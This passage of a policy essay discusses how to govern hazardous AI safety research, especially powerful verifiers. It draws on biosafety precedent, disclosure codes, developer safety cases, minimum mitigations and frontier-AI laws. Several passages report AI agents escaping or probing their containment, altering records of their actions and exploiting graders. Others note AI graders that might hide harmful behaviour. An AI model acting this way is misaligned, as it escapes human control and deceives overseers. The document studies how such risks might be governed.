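"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" identifies four risks in sharing AI safety research with a rival. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in a jointly built system. The paper argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways of checking compliance with agreements than on infrastructure and evaluations of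 AI models. Shared computers can run harmful projects as well as safety experiments, and techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities in a test can also improve the model in ordinary use.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could guide a state that wants to build a system with that ability. Sharing a general verifier of research would carry the same risk.

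Limiting what each side can learn may make some cooperation possible. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Two governments could similarly agree that a jointly run verifier would return only a single pass or fail for each finished model. Each would still worry that the other had built in a secret way to pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest openly developing tools for checking compliance and paying people to find flaws in them, but governments can't do that with a verifier they consider too dangerous to publish.

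## Norms and rules for deciding what to restrict

Someone has to decide that a verifier is dangerous before anyone can restrict it. A workable procedure specifies who decides, what test they apply and how the researchers can appeal. AI research has few such procedures, while biologists have been developing theirs for about fifty years.

### What biologists tried

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that spliced DNA from one organism into another, because nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria could cause disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out how the research could resume. They agreed to match the safeguards to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside it. The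 weakened bacteria limited the harm an escape could do, and giving a verifier a narrow target does the same.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. After Asilomar, then, the work went ahead and the limits changed with the evidence, which is what supporters of containment hope for. But most of the people who set the rules wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they left deliberate misuse off the agenda. NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, whereas no public funder has that leverage over companies that pay for their own AI research.

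Laboratories now use four biosafety levels, set out in a manual from NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for pathogens that often kill, can spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. Level 4 staff work in suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets. The laboratory and its safety committee choose a level by assessing both the microbe and the planned procedure. The levels give inspectors and researchers in different countries a shared vocabulary, but researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing still caught the SARS virus in their laboratories in 2003 and 2004.

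Software doesn't fit this scheme well. Biologists can assign a microbe to a level because they know what disease it causes. The danger of a verifier depends on which model someone trains with it and how much computing power they have, so the same file could be nearly harmless at a small university and hazardous at a large AI company. OpenAI's agents also searched for ways out of their containment, which a virus doesn't do.

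A dispute over bird flu research tested whether scientists could restrict results after the work was finished. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. Flu researchers then began a pause in this kind of work that lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised manuscripts, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and journals published both papers in full.

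One obstacle was the lack of a practical way to send the methods only to the people who needed them. The board also took up the question only after the experiments were over and the manuscripts were with journals. A verifier's makers have an easier task in one respect, because they can publish their test results and keep the weights private. They would still do better to decide what to restrict before they build the verifier.

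US policy has since moved the decision earlier. Under rules the White House issued in 2024, researchers would first compare their project with a list of dangerous agents and a list of worrying outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A committee at their institution would check their assessment, and the funding agency would have to approve a plan for reducing the risk. Work that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would need a further review by the agency's parent department.

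These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to govern research done without federal money, which the grant system can't reach. Grant conditions would also miss most of the leading AI companies' research.

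The AI field could most easily borrow this system's list of outcomes. For a verifier, the list could include failing a narrowness test like the one the payroll team planned. The list of agents is harder to copy because nobody has a catalogue of dangerous verifiers.

### Early norms for publishing AI research

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November 2019. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That lack of evidence doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little danger to begin with. OpenAI chose the stages itself, and outsiders who disagreed could only criticise the decision or, like the two students at Brown, build their own copy.

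In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations for responsible publication. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work and to discuss harms routinely. It asked research leaders to review those effects earlier in a project and to praise staff who spotted them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider possible effects in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations were voluntary and left each institution to decide what counted as too risky.

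### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure. Navaie mainly objects that safety researchers make claims outsiders can't check. He wants them to publish their code, data and analysis plans by default, with exceptions for information hazards and commercial secrets. The procedure has four levels of disclosure, which a team could apply to a verifier as follows.

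| Level | What the team releases | Possible use for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | The payroll gateway and its proof |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without weights, prompts or attack details that would add to capability | A paper on a general verifier that omits its weights |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted people who repeat or attack the work | The weights, on a computer that outside testers can use |
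| L3, delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now, and the material later | Newly found faults, until users have a repair |

A review committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert on the subject. When the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer if the work is claimed to reduce a catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify deploying a system, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

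The members must answer five questions in writing:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is that, and how much harm would it do?
3. Could redaction, aggregation or controlled access reduce the danger?
4. Which disclosure level applies?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will the committee reconsider?

If any answer is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. When the team withholds material, it records in a public log what kind of material it is, the level, the review date and who signed. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent or that the review date has passed. A second committee then hears the case, and at least half of its members must be new.

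Navaie's code requires a team to justify withholding something, whereas Conjecture's policy made secrecy the default and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to share. The difference matters most when nobody can estimate the danger, as with the first verifier that can judge open-ended research. Such a verifier would stay secret under Conjecture's rules, while Navaie's committee would struggle to answer the question about expected harm and might therefore have to refuse the restriction.

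The public log could also create what Bostrom called an attention hazard, since rivals could learn from it that a team had built something worth hiding. An outsider who appeals can't see the material and may have to argue from a short description of it. The procedure also covers only what a team releases. A team could build a very dangerous verifier, use it to train its own model and still comply, as long as it documented what it withheld. To catch that, the code would have to require an earlier review, like the one in US pathogen policy.

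### What the pilot found

Navaie supports the case for outside checking with a pilot survey of ten alignment papers. Four were about learning from human feedback, three about attacking or testing models for safety, two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed limitations in some depth, and only one passed the transparency check.

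Ten papers are very few. When a survey finds no cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers the limit is 27.8%, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could still cite an independent check. If the planned survey of at least 30 papers also found no such citations in its first 30, the limit would fall to about 11%.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in classifying the papers. The principal investigator classified all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The measure also puts new papers at a disadvantage, because another team can seldom repeat an experiment before it is first published, and a paper can't cite a replication that appears two years later. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what researchers do before they publish than of how often anyone ever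 checks their results. Navaie calls the figures indicative and doesn't claim that they describe the whole field.

He also scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 (the practice is absent) to 2 (the paper meets the standard). The text says that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published averages don't bear this out. They were 0.75 for work on human feedback, 0 for attacks and safety tests, and 1 for each of the other two groups. The average over all eight papers is

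(4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.625

A score of 1 can mean that a team made its work easier to check but nobody checked it, so this is compatible with the pilot. A second reader scored three of the eight papers and gave the same score in 83% of cases. That suggests people can apply the scheme consistently, but three papers are too few to establish it.

A laboratory has little reason to adopt the code alone, because it would have to pay for reviews and hostile replications that its competitors would not. Navaie suggests that conferences require the practices for acceptance, that regulators write them into existing rules, and that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims. Funding these attempts would help with verifiers even without the other measures, because a verifier is more useful to a safety team when outsiders have tried to fool it than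 when only its makers have tested it.

### What developers require of themselves

For AI companies, the main decision is often whether to continue a training run, long before there is anything to publish. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

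*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's contribution is to tie the requirement to the kind of training in which a verifier's scores have the most effect.

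Some of the proposed evidence is a direct response to the July attack. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions on systems that allow each entry to be written only once. That would help settle the disagreement between METR and OpenAI about which records agents had altered. OpenAI also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and stop if this passes a set threshold. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

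OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Other developers have similar arrangements. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 overview, lists Google DeepMind's internal safety councils, and Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. These groups can stop a project quickly because they have access to it and authority over the staff. But they all belong to the developer or answer to its interests in some way, so a disagreement among them stays private unless somebody reveals it.

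Outside opinion of these policies is mixed. In a July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute said that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if fully carried out. He also noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could give them a common test for hazardous training runs, though they would have set it up themselves.

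### Minimum safeguards for automated research

An earlier attempt at a common test came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the group agreed on two thresholds and on the safeguards a developer should have in place before reaching each one.

A developer passes one threshold when AI agents do most of its research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up the agents would hurt the company's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and should have tools that reveal any large unauthorised use of computing power by agents.

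A developer passes the other threshold when agents could, within about a year, improve AI to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before passing this threshold, the developer should be ready to tell its government promptly about catastrophic risks and should have security good enough to stop determined states, insiders and the AI itself from stealing its software.

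These definitions are more precise than words such as "significantly" in MIRI's draft agreement, but a company can't measure either threshold without much guesswork, because it would have to estimate what would happen if it dismissed half its researchers. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as non-binding aids to communication. They also warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed a threshold will start too late.

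Clymer and colleagues say developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, because an AI that grades other models could deliberately fail to report harmful behaviour. They also describe a feedback loop in which a model produces training data, learns from it and then produces better data. A verifier that picks out the good examples would strengthen that loop, but they don't propose any limit on building one.

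### What the law requires before release

Most binding rules cover models that are on the market or about to be. The table shows what the main rules require of a developer before that stage.

| Rule | What it asks before release | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will | Binding, with fines |
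| EU code of practice | Risk assessments at set points during development, protection of the weights, and a safety report by the time the model goes on sale | Voluntary, but signing is a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A public safety framework that covers internal use, regular summaries of those risks for the state, and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Binding, mainly on large developers with models above 10²⁶ operations |
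| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Developers that sign the code of practice, however, promise to manage risks while a model is still in training. Europe's stricter rules for research are therefore voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties once its model is on sale.

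California's law covers some internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both laws. Its process covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) treats its other internal practices as exceeding current legal requirements, so it could change them without breaking these laws.

A serious escape may also fall outside the duty to report. Under California's definition, losing control of a model is a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the July break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. Another part of the definition, on models that deceive their developers, might apply to some escapes. The EU code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in better.

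The federal government has added little that a court could enforce. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no US federal law specifically governs these models. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord in September 2026. An outside auditor might examine how a company decides which research to run, but the accord has no formal mechanism for enforcing the auditor's advice.

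### The scientists' letter and Yann LeCun

On 13 October 2026, 463 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a letter asking for stricter rules. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that they wrote it after talking to people in AI and computer security about models that had escaped during tests.

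dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI capable of cyberattacks should begin by putting those models behind an air gap. An international body should then set standards for safer ways to give them more access, including to the internet. Developers should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make the reports public.

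The air gap is a starting point that the standards are supposed to replace where they can. Biologists did something similar after 1974, when they stopped certain experiments and then allowed them again under rules that loosened with experience. The letter's plan is harder to carry out because commercial services already depend on models that can find flaws in software. A strict reading of "deploying" would disconnect those services from their customers. Someone would also have to decide which models count as capable of cyberattacks, and developers would have a strong interest in that decision.

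Mandatory reports look like the most practical of the three proposals. Aviation regulators have long required airlines to report serious incidents so that others can avoid the same fault. A developer could promptly report the cause and consequences of an escape but keep the technique private until everyone affected had made repairs. But governments disagree about whether they need new rules. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, and the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hold back innovation.

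Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and left Meta to found AMI Labs, did not sign the letter. Before it came out, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do.

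The signatories partly agree with him. Their letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They differ from him on what better engineering would achieve by itself, since the letter also asks for more research into making models behave predictably. The July attack gives some support to each side, because OpenAI had left its agents a route to the internet but hadn't asked them to investigate the scorer.

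LeCun's view is also compatible with common standards. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Aircraft makers follow detailed rules, and a public authority must approve a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. If sandboxes failed because companies built them badly, a body that set standards for them and collected reports of failures would address the problem he describes. He could support that part of the letter and still reject its warnings about the future.

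### Where verifier research stands

None of these norms identifies verifier research as a hazard. OpenAI's guidelines deal with graders that a model might exploit, and Clymer and colleagues warn about graders that might lie. Both address the danger that a verifier will judge badly, but not the danger that it will judge well and so become a better reward signal. ARIA planned rules for a powerful verifier but never opened the laboratory they were meant for. MIRI's draft agreement would cover some verifiers because of their effects, but no government has adopted it.

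The legal thresholds are also likely to miss them. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. Suppose a team builds a judge with 4 billion parameters, the size of the one that Tong and colleagues used, from a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The training took about

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²³ operations

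That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The extra training that turns the model into a judge adds little compute. The letter's air gap wouldn't apply either, unless the judge could help with cyberattacks.

A large model trained on the judge's scores might well pass those thresholds. Its developer would then have to assess the model's risks, but the team that built the judge could already have published the judge without asking anyone. A conference or funder could close part of this gap with fairly little effort by asking teams to run a narrowness test on a new verifier and report any gain in general ability before release. If the gain was large, a committee like Navaie's could decide what to withhold while the team still had the only copy.
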